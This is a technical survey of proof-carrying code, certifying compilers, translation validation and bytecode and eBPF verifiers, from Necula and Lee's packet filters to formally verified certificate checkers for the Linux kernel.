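The verification condition is that the precondition implies the condition for line 1, whatever the registers and memory contain. The proof is short because both parts of that condition already appear in the precondition. Without line 2, r0 + 8 would have to be writable in every case. The precondition doesn't guarantee this when the tag is zero, so the producer could not prove the resulting verification condition.

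Necula and Lee's own program loads the data word before it tests the tag, to suit the processor's timing, and it finds the tag by adding 8 to r0 and then subtracting 8. The proof therefore has to show that r0 + 8 − 8 = r0, which in 64-bit arithmetic is true only if r0 starts between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1. Their theorem prover found the proof automatically, and their checker validated it in 1.4 milliseconds.

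The proof assumes that nothing else changes the tag between lines 1 and 3. If another processor set the tag to zero in that interval, the store would break the rule even though the kernel had accepted the proof. Necula and Lee describe a stricter policy in which the tag is a lock that the code must acquire before writing and release before returning.

### Loops

The backward calculation finishes because every branch in the example goes forward. In a loop, it would keep returning to the same line. The producer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time the program reaches the start of the loop. The generator splits the program there and computes a formula for each piece. Together, the formulas require that the invariant holds on arrival, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition at the end. The kernel doesn't have to trust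 the invariant, because a wrong one makes at least one of these formulas false.

To prove that a function that adds up the numbers in a list reads only permitted addresses, *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) uses the invariant that one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer. This invariant doesn't prove that the sum is correct.

Necula and Lee also certified a routine that computes checksums for network packets. It had 39 hand-tuned instructions, ran twice as fast as the kernel's C version, and took 3.6 milliseconds to validate. But they had to write its loop invariant by hand, which they considered the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

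### Proofs as typed terms

Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), which turns proof checking into type checking. Compilers use types to check, for example, that a function expecting a number doesn't receive text. In LF, each formula A has a type, pf(A), whose members are the proofs of A. The rule for deriving B from A and "A implies B" is a function that takes a member of pf(A implies B) and a member of pf(A) and returns a member of pf(B).

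In the table example, the precondition provides a proof p that if mem[r0] ≠ 0, then r0 + 8 is writable. On the path to the store, the program has already tested the tag, so the producer may assume a proof u that mem[r0] ≠ 0. Applying the rule to p and u gives a proof that r0 + 8 is writable. If the producer used a proof that r0 is readable instead of u, the types wouldn't match and the checker would reject the term. Necula and Lee's type checker took about five pages of C.

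LF proofs can be very long because they repeat the same formulas many times. Omitting whatever the checker can reconstruct makes them shorter. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a further step called oracle-based checking. When several candidates could fill a gap, the proof stores only the number of the right one, so a choice among eight takes three bits. As with the hints in LRAT proofs, a wrong number can't make a sound checker accept a false claim. But the checker needs extra code to rebuild the missing parts, and users have to trust that code as part of the kernel.

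### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested proof-carrying code on four packet filters written by hand in assembly language. Their safety policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and branch only forward, which guarantees that the filter finishes.

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Validation (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
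| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code, and generating each one took 5 to 10 seconds. Validation took roughly 1 to 3 milliseconds. Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network and compared them with three alternatives:

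- The BSD Packet Filter (BPF) interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses. It was about ten times slower.
- Software fault isolation (SFI) adds instructions that keep memory accesses within a permitted region. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster.
- Modula-3 is a type-safe language whose compiler adds checks where it can't rule out an error. Its filters were also slower than the proof-carrying ones.

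The proof-carrying TCP filter's faster running time made up for its validation time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with SFI. At the network's average of about 1,000 packets per second, 28,000 packets took about 28 seconds.

The comparison with SFI is the most informative because both versions used the same hand-written code, so the difference comes from the run-time checks. The other two comparisons also reflect the hand-tuning. For example, Necula and Lee had no way to tell the Modula-3 compiler that every packet has at least 64 bytes, so the compiler kept some unnecessary checks. None of the four filters contains a loop, so the experiment avoided the hardest part of proof generation.

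### What happens when someone alters the code

An attacker might change the code or the proof before it reaches the kernel. Suppose the attacker changes line 3 of the table program so that it writes to r0 + 16, which belongs to another entry. The kernel computes the formula from the altered code, so the formula now requires r0 + 16 to be writable. The old proof doesn't establish this, so the kernel rejects it.

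If the attacker makes line 3 store r3 instead of r2, the formula stays the same and the kernel accepts the program. The program is still safe for the kernel, but it may write the wrong value into the user's data. Necula and Lee's claim that tampering is either detected or harmless is therefore true only for what the policy protects. A digital signature would reveal this change, so a cautious user might want both a signature and a proof.

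### Foundational proof-carrying code

The kernel's safety still depends on the generator and the axioms being correct, and both grow when producers use full programming languages. The policy for Java's type system has about 150 proof rules, according to Necula's textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code*. In SpecialJ, a Java system, the generator alone has 23,000 lines of C, according to Appel's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001). A bug in the generator could result in the producer proving the wrong formula and the kernel checking the proof against that same formula. People had proved such rules sound only by hand, sometimes for simplified versions of the rules.

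*A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felty, 2000) defines safety in terms of the machine itself. For each instruction, it specifies in logic how the contents of the registers and memory after execution depend on their contents before. A forbidden read or write has no next state, so a program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. This definition depends only on the machine and the policy, so the kernel no longer needs a verification-condition generator.

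Appel and Felty turn the typing rules into lemmas that the producer has to prove. Under one rule, if address v holds a pair whose parts have types A and B, then mem[v] has type A and mem[v + 1] has type B (each word takes one address on their example machine). Earlier systems took this rule as an axiom. Appel and Felty define "holds a pair" to mean that both addresses are readable and that their contents have the right types, so the rule follows from the definition. A producer who uses another language can define other types without changing the kernel's policy.

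To prove a program safe, they use an inductive invariant that covers every instruction. Their smallest example has two:

- At address 100, load mem[r1] into r2.
- At address 101, jump to the address in r7.

The invariant is that the program is still in memory and that one of the following holds:

- The processor is at 100, r1 is readable, and r7 holds a safe return address.
- The processor is at 101, and r7 holds a safe return address.
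- The processor has reached a safe return address.

The precondition puts the processor in the first case, the load takes it to the second, and the jump takes it to the third. The invariant has to include the condition that the program is still in memory, because a program could otherwise overwrite its own instructions.

### The size of the trusted base

Appel and colleagues built as small a checker as they could for programs on Sparc processors. The kernel has to trust these parts:

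| Trusted part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| How the Sparc encodes instructions | 460 |
| What the instructions do | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Checker, in C | 803 |
| Total | 2,668 |

Appel and colleagues put SpecialJ's trusted base at 36,000 lines, more than thirteen times the 2,668 lines in their own. The two systems handle different source languages, and they admit that counting lines is a crude measure, but a person can realistically read 2,668 lines. The checker compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, so a very cautious user could read those too, to rule out a back door inserted by the compiler.

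More than half of the trusted lines describe the Sparc processor. An independent program, Twelf, can check the same proofs, but Appel and colleagues had no second processor description to compare with theirs. If their description of an instruction had been wrong, both checkers would have accepted proofs that might not hold for a real Sparc.

In *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues keep the verification condition generator and prove it sound in Isabelle. They demonstrate this on a simple assembly language. Appel had warned that such a proof would be daunting for a full-scale generator.

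### Recursive types and mutable references

Because the trusted base is smaller, the producer has much more to prove. By 2001 Appel's group had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs. One collection of lemmas was 287,285 lines long when written out in full, and the small checker type-checked it in 9.4 seconds. The project began in 1999, and according to the history on Princeton University's page *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, all the pieces were completed in 2005.

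Much of the difficulty came from defining types without circular reasoning. Lists are a fairly easy recursive type because the definition can start with the empty list and keep adding longer ones. Object-oriented programs rely on a harder kind, in which a type E includes functions that take members of E as arguments. A function f belongs to E only if it is safe on every member of E, which may include f itself. Building E up in stages doesn't work either, because each new member is another argument that f has to handle, and f may not be safe on it even if f qualified earlier.

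Appel and David McAllester removed this circularity by counting steps. In their definition, a value belongs to E "for k steps" if no program that runs for fewer than k instructions can detect that it doesn't. Calling a function takes at least one step, so the definition for k steps depends only on the definitions for fewer steps.

Mutable references, memory locations whose contents can change, caused a worse problem. A new value in one location can invalidate what the proof has established about data elsewhere, so the proof needs a table of the type that each location must keep. But whether a value has a given type then depends on the table, so a type becomes a condition on tables that themselves contain types. No collection of types can satisfy this definition, because any collection has more possible conditions on its members than it has members. Appel wrote that this problem had them "stumped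 for over a year".

*Semantic Foundations for Typed Assembly Languages* (Ahmed, Appel and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that uses step counting for both problems. Its compiler needs mutable references to represent ordinary functions in the language ML. The method still can't handle a location that changes from one type to another. In the finished system, the checker first verifies a proof that the typing rules are sound, then uses those rules to check programs. A program therefore needs only its type information, not a complete proof starting from the machine's definition. Tools for proving programs correct, including Iris and VST, later adopted the step-counting method.

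### Why few systems adopted it

Necula and Lee foresaw most of the obstacles in 1996. Generating the proofs was probably the most serious. No algorithm can prove every true formula of this kind, and somebody has to find the loop invariants. The producer can add run-time checks to make the proof easier, but this gives up some of the speed that justified the method.

Proof generation works best when the original program is already type-safe. As the textbook chapter *Typed Assembly Language* points out, programmers then do the hard part of the proof by rewriting the program until it passes the type checker. A certifying compiler can carry the type information down to machine code. But a user who needs only type safety can often get it more simply, by running a checker on typed bytecode or by compiling the source with a trusted compiler. Proof-carrying code is most useful for stricter properties,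 such as correct use of locks or limits on memory use, where ordinary types don't give the producer a ready-made proof.

Proof size was a smaller obstacle. At each branch, the generator can copy the formula for the rest of the program, so twenty successive branches can produce more than a million copies. The packet filters led to far fewer. The producer can also put invariants between branches to limit this copying, and later systems shared or omitted repeated parts of proofs.

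The parties also have to agree on a policy. A proof for one kernel is useless to another with a different precondition, and a proof about Alpha code doesn't cover a Sparc. Necula and Lee suggested that a producer could propose its own policy, which the kernel could allow after checking that it implies some basic notion of safety. The foundational version removes the need to agree on types, but both sides still need the same logic, machine description and definition of safety. Kernel designers have little reason to publish these until producers can supply proofs, and producers have little reason to build the tools until kernels accept the proofs. A kernel can avoid this problem by analysing the code itself, as Linux does for most of its small loadable filters.

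## Certifying compilers and translation validation

Compilers are well placed to produce the proofs that made proof-carrying code laborious, because they work out many of the necessary facts while translating the program. But a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one, so a proof about source code may not hold for the compiled code. *Language-Parametric Compiler Validation with Application to LLVM* (2021) notes that the seL4 project had to build its own check of the compiled code before its proof could cover the code that runs.

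There are three main ways to avoid trusting a compiler's output blindly:

- **Compiler verification:** someone proves once that the compiler translates every program faithfully.
- **Certifying compilation:** the compiler attaches a proof that each output has some property, usually memory safety.
- **Translation validation:** a separate program compares the output with the source after each run.

A certifying compiler's proof doesn't show that the translation is faithful, since code that returns the wrong answer can still be memory-safe.

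### Touchstone and Java

*The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes Touchstone, which compiles a type-safe subset of C to machine code for the DEC Alpha. One example program in the paper sums the elements of an array. In the source language, every access to a[i] includes a check that i is at least 0 and less than the array's length. Touchstone removes this check where it can prove that the check always succeeds, which makes the code faster but harder to certify.

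To help the proof along, the compiler translates the source types into statements about registers. For the array program it supplies:

- a precondition, that one register holds the address of an array of integers and another holds its length
- a loop invariant, that the running total is an integer and i ≥ 0
- a postcondition, that the result is an integer

The compiler infers i ≥ 0 because i starts at 0 and only increases. The verification-condition generator then requires a proof that reading the address a + 4i is safe (each integer takes four bytes). The loop invariant gives i ≥ 0, the loop test gives i < length, and a rule of the safety policy makes any access within these limits safe. The theorem prover can prove such formulas easily because the compiler had to prove the same facts to remove the bounds check.

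On eight test programs, the proofs were on average 2.5 times the size of the machine code. Compiling took 72% of the total time, proving took 22%, and generating the formulas and checking the proofs took 3% each. The compiled programs ran about 10% faster than those from GCC and about 12% slower than those from DEC's compiler, although neither compiler checked array bounds. Three programs needed a one-line precondition from the programmer. Two others kept some run-time checks because their array indices depended on the contents of other data.

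Proving safety also turned out to be a good test of the compiler. During development, Necula and Lee's certifier caught a large number of compiler bugs. They found only one that escaped it, because the compiler's output was still type-safe. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small compiler whose source language had no function pointers, recursive data structures or floating-point numbers.

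Colby, Lee and Necula, three developers of SpecialJ, extended the approach to a fuller language. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (2000) describes their compiler, which turns Java bytecode into x86 machine code with a proof of type safety. It handled objects, exceptions and floating-point numbers, but didn't yet support threads or remove array checks. The proofs were 10–40% of the code size. Necula and Rahul report an average of 12% for compiled Java with oracle-based checking, and call this a thirtyfold improvement. That implies their older proofs were about 3.6 times as large as the code, so the two reports probably cover different proof formats.

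In *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers* (2008), Condit, Chen and colleagues carried types through a large compiler with extensive optimizations. They also verified much of the interface between the compiled code and its runtime system.

### Comparing the output with the source

In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking that each translation a compiler produces is faithful to its source program. Their compiler translated SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. One example program reads a number, counts down to 1, and then reads the next, so the inputs 3 and 5 produce 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The C version calls a function once for each step. Partway through the function, its variables may not match any state of the SIGNAL program, so Pnueli and colleagues compare the two programs at only one point,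 just before the function's last assignment. An analyser either proves that the SIGNAL program allows every sequence of states the C program can produce at that point, or finds a counterexample. A small checker then confirms any proof.

Necula's *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (2000) describes a validator for GCC that compares the program before and after each optimization pass. It treats the two versions as equivalent if they make the same function calls and return the same results, with the same memory contents at each call and return, and if either both finish or neither does.

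Suppose a compiler moves the computation g + 3 out of a loop that fills an array:

| Original | Optimized |
|---|---|
| 1. i = 0 | A. j = 0 |
| | B. s = g + 3 |
| 2. if i ≥ n, return i | C. if j ≥ n, return j |
| 3. a[i] = g + 3 | D. a[j] = s |
| 4. i = i + 1, go to 2 | E. j = j + 1, go to C |

The certificate for this change is a simulation relation, a list of matching points in the two programs with the conditions that must hold there:

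| Original at | Optimized at | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | same n, same memory |
| 2 | C | same n, same memory, i = j, s = g + 3 |

The checker starts from each row, assumes its conditions, and follows both programs until they return or reach another matching pair:

- From 1 and A, the programs reach 2 and C with i = j = 0 and s = g + 3, and neither has changed the memory.
- From 2 and C, the two tests agree because i = j. If the loop ends, both programs return the same number.
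- If the loop continues, both write the same value to the same place and add 1 to their counters. The conditions hold again at 2 and C, provided that the write to the array didn't change g.

A simulation relation is therefore an inductive invariant for two programs running side by side. The proviso about g is needed because a could be a pointer, with a[0] at the same memory location as g. In that case, with g = 1 and n = 2, the original program writes 4 and then 7, while the optimized one writes 4 twice. If a and g are separate global variables, GCC and Necula's validator both assume that they don't overlap. A write beyond the end of the array could still change g, but C leaves the effect of such a write undefined, so compilers may ignore the possibility.

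### False alarms

GCC doesn't output a simulation relation, so Necula's validator has to infer one. It matches the branches in the two versions of the program using clues such as the order of function calls and the source line numbers. It then replaces each variable with an expression for its value. For example, "t = 5 + i; u = i·5; return t + u" becomes "return (5 + i) + (i·5)", and so does a version that computes u first or uses other variable names. This leaves a set of equations for the validator to simplify.

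If it can't match a branch or prove an equation, it raises an alarm. Many alarms are false, meaning that the translation is correct but the validator couldn't show it. No validator can avoid this completely without missing some errors, because deciding whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent is impossible in general. Necula compiled GCC with itself, about 5,900 functions, and measured how often each step failed:

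| Optimization | Branches not matched | Equations not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying branches | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Reusing repeated expressions | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Loops | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Assigning registers | 0% | 0.1% |
| Reordering instructions | 0% | 0.01% |

The validator raises an alarm if it fails to prove even one equation, and a typical pass produced about 270 equations per function. For some optimizations, it raised false alarms on about a tenth of the functions. Someone has to investigate every alarm, which is bearable for a compiler's developers but not for its ordinary users. Validating a pass also took about four times as long as running it. The validator detected two known bugs in an older version of GCC, but in one case it also raised three false alarms on a program of only 100 lines.

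A concrete counterexample shows that a validator's alarm is real. *GCC Translation Validation* (2022) gives one for a function that combines two shifted copies of a byte x. When the shift y is at most 7 places, the function rotates the byte's bits. With x = 198 and y = 13, it should return 24, because the left shift pushes every bit out of the byte. After GCC 12.2 optimized the function, it returned 216, the result of rotating x by 13 places.

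Namjoshi and Zuck (2013) propose that the optimizer write down the relation between the original and optimized programs as a certificate, so that the validator doesn't have to guess it. The relations they use are stuttering simulations, in which one program may take several steps while the other takes none. Under mild conditions, every correct transformation has a certificate of this form, and the certificates for successive passes combine into one. However, the compiler's developers have to add the code that writes the certificates, and the checker still has to prove the conditions in them.

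### CompCert

CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy's team began developing in 2005, combines a proof of the compiler with validation. The team proved most of the compiler's passes correct in Rocq. If the source program has no undefined behaviour and CompCert compiles it, the correctness theorem guarantees that the compiled program does only what the source allows.

Register allocation is one of the passes that CompCert leaves unproved, checking the result instead. Processors have few registers, so variables have to share them, and a good allocator uses complicated heuristics that would be hard to verify. Suppose a program reads x, then reads y, and returns x + y, and the allocator puts both variables in register r1. The validator works backward from the addition, where r1 would have to hold both x and y. The preceding instruction writes y into r1, overwriting x, so the validator rejects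 the allocation.

Leroy's team proved that this validator accepts only faithful translations. A bug in the allocator can then stop the compilation but can't produce wrong code, and developers can change its heuristics without changing the proof. Necula's validator had no such proof, so a bug in it might hide a bug in GCC. Researchers have since used proved validators to add optimizations that CompCert lacked, including lazy code motion, which can move computations like g + 3 out of loops. CompCert still optimizes much less aggressively than GCC or LLVM.

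Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) provide the best independent evidence about CompCert in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They generated random C programs, compiled them with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program. CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in a part of its front end that the proof didn't cover. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong code from the early 2011 development version of CompCert.

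They also found a fault in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The proof was correct for the model, but the model set no limit on address offsets, while certain instructions on the real processor have only 16 bits for them. As a result, CompCert generated an offset of −44,432, which doesn't fit. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into binary code, rejected it.

### Alive2 and undefined behaviour

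Necula's validator reported too many false errors. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a validator for LLVM, is designed to avoid them. It uses an SMT solver to compare a function before and after optimization, and needs no changes to the compiler. However, it checks loops only up to a fixed number of iterations. If the limit is 8 and the optimized code first goes wrong on the tenth iteration, Alive2 misses the bug. A successful check is therefore weaker than a proof of equivalence, and also depends on the solver being correct.

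A validator needs precise rules for undefined behaviour to avoid false alarms. For example, LLVM may replace the signed-integer test x + 1 > x with "true". The two differ when x is the largest possible integer and the sum wraps round to a negative number, but C leaves signed overflow undefined, so any answer is acceptable there. A validator that required equal results would raise a false alarm. Alive2 instead checks for refinement, which means the optimized program may do only what the original was allowed to do.

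Refinement can also fail for changes that look harmless, such as replacing 2·x with x + x. LLVM has a special value, undef, which may be different each time the program reads it. If x is undef, 2·x is still even, but x + x reads x twice and might get 3 and then 4, for a total of 7.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which the developers had fixed by publication. Their work also led to eight corrections to LLVM's language reference, where developers had disagreed or been unclear about what the original program was allowed to do.

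### Language models as optimizers

Language models can also propose optimizations for a validator to check. In *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024), an early example, Taneja, Laird and colleagues had language models rewrite loops to process several array elements at once. The rewritten loops ran up to 9.4 times as fast as code from conventional compilers. After running tests, the researchers used Alive2 to compare each rewritten loop with the original, and it verified 38.2% of the benchmark. The remainder included both wrong translations and loops that were too hard for Alive2, so the figure reflects the validator's limits as well as the models' errors.

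Short pieces of code are easier to validate. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Missed Peephole Optimizations* (2025), Xu and colleagues asked models for faster versions of short instruction sequences and used a translation validator to reject the wrong ones. They found optimizations that LLVM was missing, some of which its developers have since adopted. But the validator checks only individual sequences, so a developer who turns one into a general rule for LLVM has to show that the rule is correct everywhere it applies.

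## Bytecode, typed assembly and operating-system kernel verifiers

Touchstone used types to generate proofs, but a type such as "this register holds the address of an integer" can itself serve as a certificate. Once someone has proved the typing rules sound, a checker only has to confirm that each instruction obeys them.

### Java stack maps

Java compilers produce bytecode, instructions for an idealized machine, and store it in class files. These files may come from an untrusted source, so the Java virtual machine verifies that they are type-safe before running them. For example, no instruction may treat an integer as the address of an object, because a program that could do this might read or change any part of memory.

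Loops make this harder. Suppose a variable holds a Cat when the program enters a loop, the loop replaces it with a Dog, and both are kinds of Animal. Bytecode doesn't declare the variable's type, so the original Java verifier had to infer it:

1. It assumed that the variable held a Cat and checked the loop.
2. At the end of the loop the variable held a Dog, so the verifier looked for the closest type that includes both, which is Animal.
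3. It checked the loop again with Animal, and this time the type stayed the same.

A method with nested loops and many variables can take several rounds. Since Java 6, released in 2006, compilers have therefore included a stack map in the class file. For every point a jump can reach, the map lists the types of the variables and of the values on the operand stack, which holds intermediate results. In the example, the entry for the start of the loop gives the variable's type as Animal. The verifier checks the loop once with that type and confirms that the Cat from before the loop and the Dog from the end of the loop are both Animals. Oracle's *The class File Format* calls this "verification by type checking".

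A stack map is an inductive invariant made of types, and the verifier doesn't have to trust it. If the entry were "Dog", the verifier would reject the program because a Cat enters the loop from outside.

The typing rules are part of the trusted computing base. Coglio (2003), in *Improving the official specification of Java bytecode verification*, warned that flaws in the official rules could produce verifiers that break security or reject legal programs. Stack maps reduce the verifier's work, but old class files still need the old inference code. One version of the format allows a virtual machine to fall back on inference when type checking fails, and OpenJDK (2022) proposed removing this option for certain invalid stack maps. The rules also change as the language grows, and OpenJDK (2026) revised them in July 2026 for a new way of initializing fields.

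Java's types don't include the length of an array, so the virtual machine still has to check array indices while the program runs.

### Typed assembly language

In 1998 Greg Morrisett, David Walker, Karl Crary and Neal Glew showed how to keep types all the way down to assembly code. In their typed assembly language, each label states which types the registers must have when the program jumps there. This fragment, in simplified notation, multiplies r1 by the number stored at address r2:

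```
start: {r1: int, r2: ptr(int), r4: code{r3: int}}
    r3 := 0
    jump loop

loop:  {r1: int, r2: ptr(int), r3: int, r4: code{r3: int}}
    if r1 = 0 jump r4
    r5 := mem[r2]
    r3 := r3 + r5
    r1 := r1 - 1
    jump loop
```

The type ptr(int) means the address of an integer, and code{r3: int} means the address of code that expects an integer in r3. The checker goes through the fragment once:

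- Before the first jump to "loop", r3 must hold an integer. The line r3 := 0 ensures this.
- The code at r4 expects an integer in r3, so the program may jump there.
- The program may read mem[r2] because r2 is the address of an integer, and r5 then holds an integer.
- The addition and subtraction leave integers in r3 and r1, so the types that "loop" requires hold again at the last jump.

If the program read mem[r1] instead, the checker would reject it, because r1 is an integer, not an address. The two lines of types are the certificate for all seven instructions. Adding instructions between the labels would require no more annotations, because the checker works out the types from one line to the next. The packet filters of 1996, by contrast, needed proofs about three times as large as the code.

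Types are this compact because they express only a few kinds of facts. These types don't show that r3 ends up holding the right product, or that the loop finishes in a reasonable time. The checker would also reject a program that added 8 to r2 to reach the next number in an array, since ptr(int) covers only one address. Hongwei Xi and Robert Harper later added array lengths to the types, but a checker then also has to confirm inequalities such as i < n.

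### WebAssembly validation

WebAssembly is a bytecode format that lets web browsers run programs written in languages such as C and Rust. Its designers made validation easy by restricting jumps. Code is arranged in nested blocks, and a program can jump only to the end of an enclosing block or the start of an enclosing loop. Each block declares the types of the values it takes from the stack and leaves on it, and each variable keeps the same type throughout a function. These declarations serve the same purpose as a stack map.

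The validator reads a function once and tracks the types on the stack. For example, "push 5, push 3, add" is valid if both numbers and the addition are 32-bit, and it leaves one 32-bit integer on the stack. If the 3 were a 64-bit integer, the validator would reject the addition.

In 2018 Conrad Watt proved in Isabelle that WebAssembly's type system is sound. At every step, a valid program can continue, has finished with results of the declared types, or traps (stops with an error). The proof exposed several problems in the official specification and influenced later versions. Watt also wrote a type checker and an interpreter and proved that they follow his formal version of the specification. The proof doesn't cover browsers' own validators and compilers.

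Validation doesn't limit which addresses a program may use, so the runtime has to keep every memory access inside the program's own region, as software fault isolation does. According to LWN, Alexei Starovoitov, a maintainer of the Linux system BPF, said in a talk that run-time checks slow such sandboxes down, while BPF programs have "practically no run-time checks".

### The eBPF verifier

eBPF runs small programs inside the Linux kernel, for example to filter packets or trace performance. It grew out of the BSD Packet Filter (BPF) that Necula and Lee used for comparison in 1996. The kernel receives bytecode with no proof of safety, so its verifier has to find the safety argument as well as check it.

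According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier first checks the program's control flow and rejects, for instance, programs with unreachable instructions. It then simulates every path from the first instruction and tracks what each register holds. R1 starts as a pointer to the program's input. After R2 = R1, R2 is also a pointer, but R2 = R1 + R1 makes R2 an ordinary number, since the sum of two pointers isn't a valid address. For each number, the verifier tracks a lower bound, an upper bound and which bits are known to be 0 or 1.

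Simulating every path takes a lot of work because each branch can double the number of paths. *State Pruning* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) gives an example with six instructions and one branch, where the verifier has to simulate nine instructions because it goes through the last three twice. To reduce this work, the verifier saves some of the states it has examined and abandons a path when it reaches a state equivalent to a saved one.

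The verifier's code is complicated and hard to get right. Daniel Xu examined changes to Linux between versions 6.3 and 6.13, and LWN reports that at least 73 bug fixes affected only the verifier's main file.

Linux developers disagree about how serious these bugs are. *No hardware memory isolation for BPF programs* (Alden, 2026) describes Yeoreum Yun's proposal to use a hardware feature to limit the memory BPF programs can reach. Yun cited several vulnerabilities from 2020 to 2023. Starovoitov replied, "None of them are security issues. They're just bugs." His reason, as quoted in a reader's comment on the article, is that permission to load eBPF programs is already almost equivalent to full control of the machine. Another reader answered that on machines that run only signed kernels, even an administrator isn't supposed to be able to change the running kernel. If Starovoitov is right, the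 verifier mainly protects against accidents, and an unsound certificate checker would matter less.

### Two writes into an 800-byte buffer

The verifier also rejects some safe programs. Cai and colleagues give the example of one that stores two stack traces (records of which functions are running) in an 800-byte buffer. The first call writes at most 800 bytes and returns the number written, u, or a negative error code. If the result is negative, the program stops. Otherwise the second call writes at most 800 − u bytes, starting at offset u in the buffer.

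For example, if the first trace takes 300 bytes, the second starts at byte 300 and takes at most 500, so it ends by byte 800. The same is true for every u, because u + (800 − u) = 800. But the verifier computes a separate interval for each quantity:

| Quantity | True value | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| Where the second write starts | u | 0 to 800 |
| Its greatest length | 800 − u | 0 to 800 |
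| Where it could end | 800 | 0 to 1,600 |

To reach byte 1,600, u would have to be 800 for the start and 0 for the length. The intervals don't record that both quantities depend on the same u, so the verifier rejects the program.

The programmer then has to rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it, often with little help from the error message. Zheng, Ji and colleagues reproduced 235 rejections in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026). They point out that the message shows where verification stopped, which may not be where the program lost the information the verifier needed.

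### Certificates for the cases the verifier can't prove

In November 2025 Sun (2025) proposed the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) to Linux developers in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. The existing verifier still analyses each program, but when it cannot prove that an operation is safe, it can ask for a proof:

1. The kernel goes back through the instructions that led to the problem and writes the values involved as exact formulas.
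2. It constructs a condition stating that the program takes this path and the operation is unsafe.
3. An ordinary program outside the kernel sends this condition to the SMT solver cvc5, which looks for a refutation.
4. The kernel checks the refutation and continues its analysis with the new fact.

For the stack traces, the condition is that 0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and u + (800 − u) > 800. The two u's cancel, which leaves 800 > 800, a contradiction. The actual certificate is 852 bytes long and has 33 steps, 20 of which deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. As in the 1996 system, the kernel computes the formula itself.

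A certificate can also show that the program never takes a particular path. In one of Sun's examples, a calculation can only produce 0 or −134. The program then tests whether the result is negative, and if so, whether it is −136. Neither value passes both tests, but the bounds and known bits that the verifier tracks don't rule out −136, so the verifier follows the impossible path and finds an error there. The proof that this path is impossible has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes, even though the example is small.

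Sun reports that BCF made it possible to verify 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in about three seconds. Sun explained that he had selected the programs from 1,588 files, some of which were compiled from the same source code with different settings. He removed duplicates by comparing how the verifier processed them, so several of the 512 may still share a source.

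Proof-Carrying BPF, which Cai and Nagarakatte introduced in 2026, moves the proof search to compile time. The compiler runs a copy of the kernel's verifier, finds the conditions the verifier can't prove, and puts the refutations in the program file, so the machine that loads the program doesn't need a solver. However, the copy has to match the verifier in the user's kernel, because a different version might require a proof that the file doesn't contain.

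### Keel

With either system the kernel doesn't have to trust the solver, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. But it does have to trust the new proof checker. BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while they were writing a formal description of how it works:

| Kind of fault | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Proof steps accepted without a check | 1 |
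| Unsound proof rules | 6 |
| Missing checks on a step's inputs | 4 |
| Memory errors | 2 |

Several of the unsound rules are true for ordinary integers but false for integers stored in a fixed number of bits. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 64 × 2 wraps round to −128, so multiplying by a positive number doesn't always preserve order. Tests with valid proofs would not reveal the unchecked steps, because the checker is right to accept those proofs. Unchecked steps made up 7.2% of the certificate steps for 361 of BCF's own test files. Cai and colleagues confirmed that a kernel with BCF's checker accepts forged certificates, some of which could let unsafe programs through.

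Their replacement, Keel, reads the same certificates. They first wrote a checker in Lean and proved it sound, using an invariant that every conclusion so far follows from the condition to be refuted. Each of the 50 proof rules preserves this invariant. So if the checker reaches a contradiction, the condition can't be true. The kernel can't run Lean programs, so Cai and colleagues then wrote a second version in a small subset of C and proved three things about it:

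- It accepts a certificate only if the Lean checker would also accept it.
- It never makes an invalid memory access, and it frees all the memory it reserves, even if a request to the kernel fails partway through.
- Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input.

To guarantee the last property, Keel sets a time budget and a memory budget before it starts. It deducts from them before every operation whose time or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if either budget runs out. This prevents a small malicious certificate from keeping the kernel busy indefinitely. No certificate in the tests exhausted either budget.

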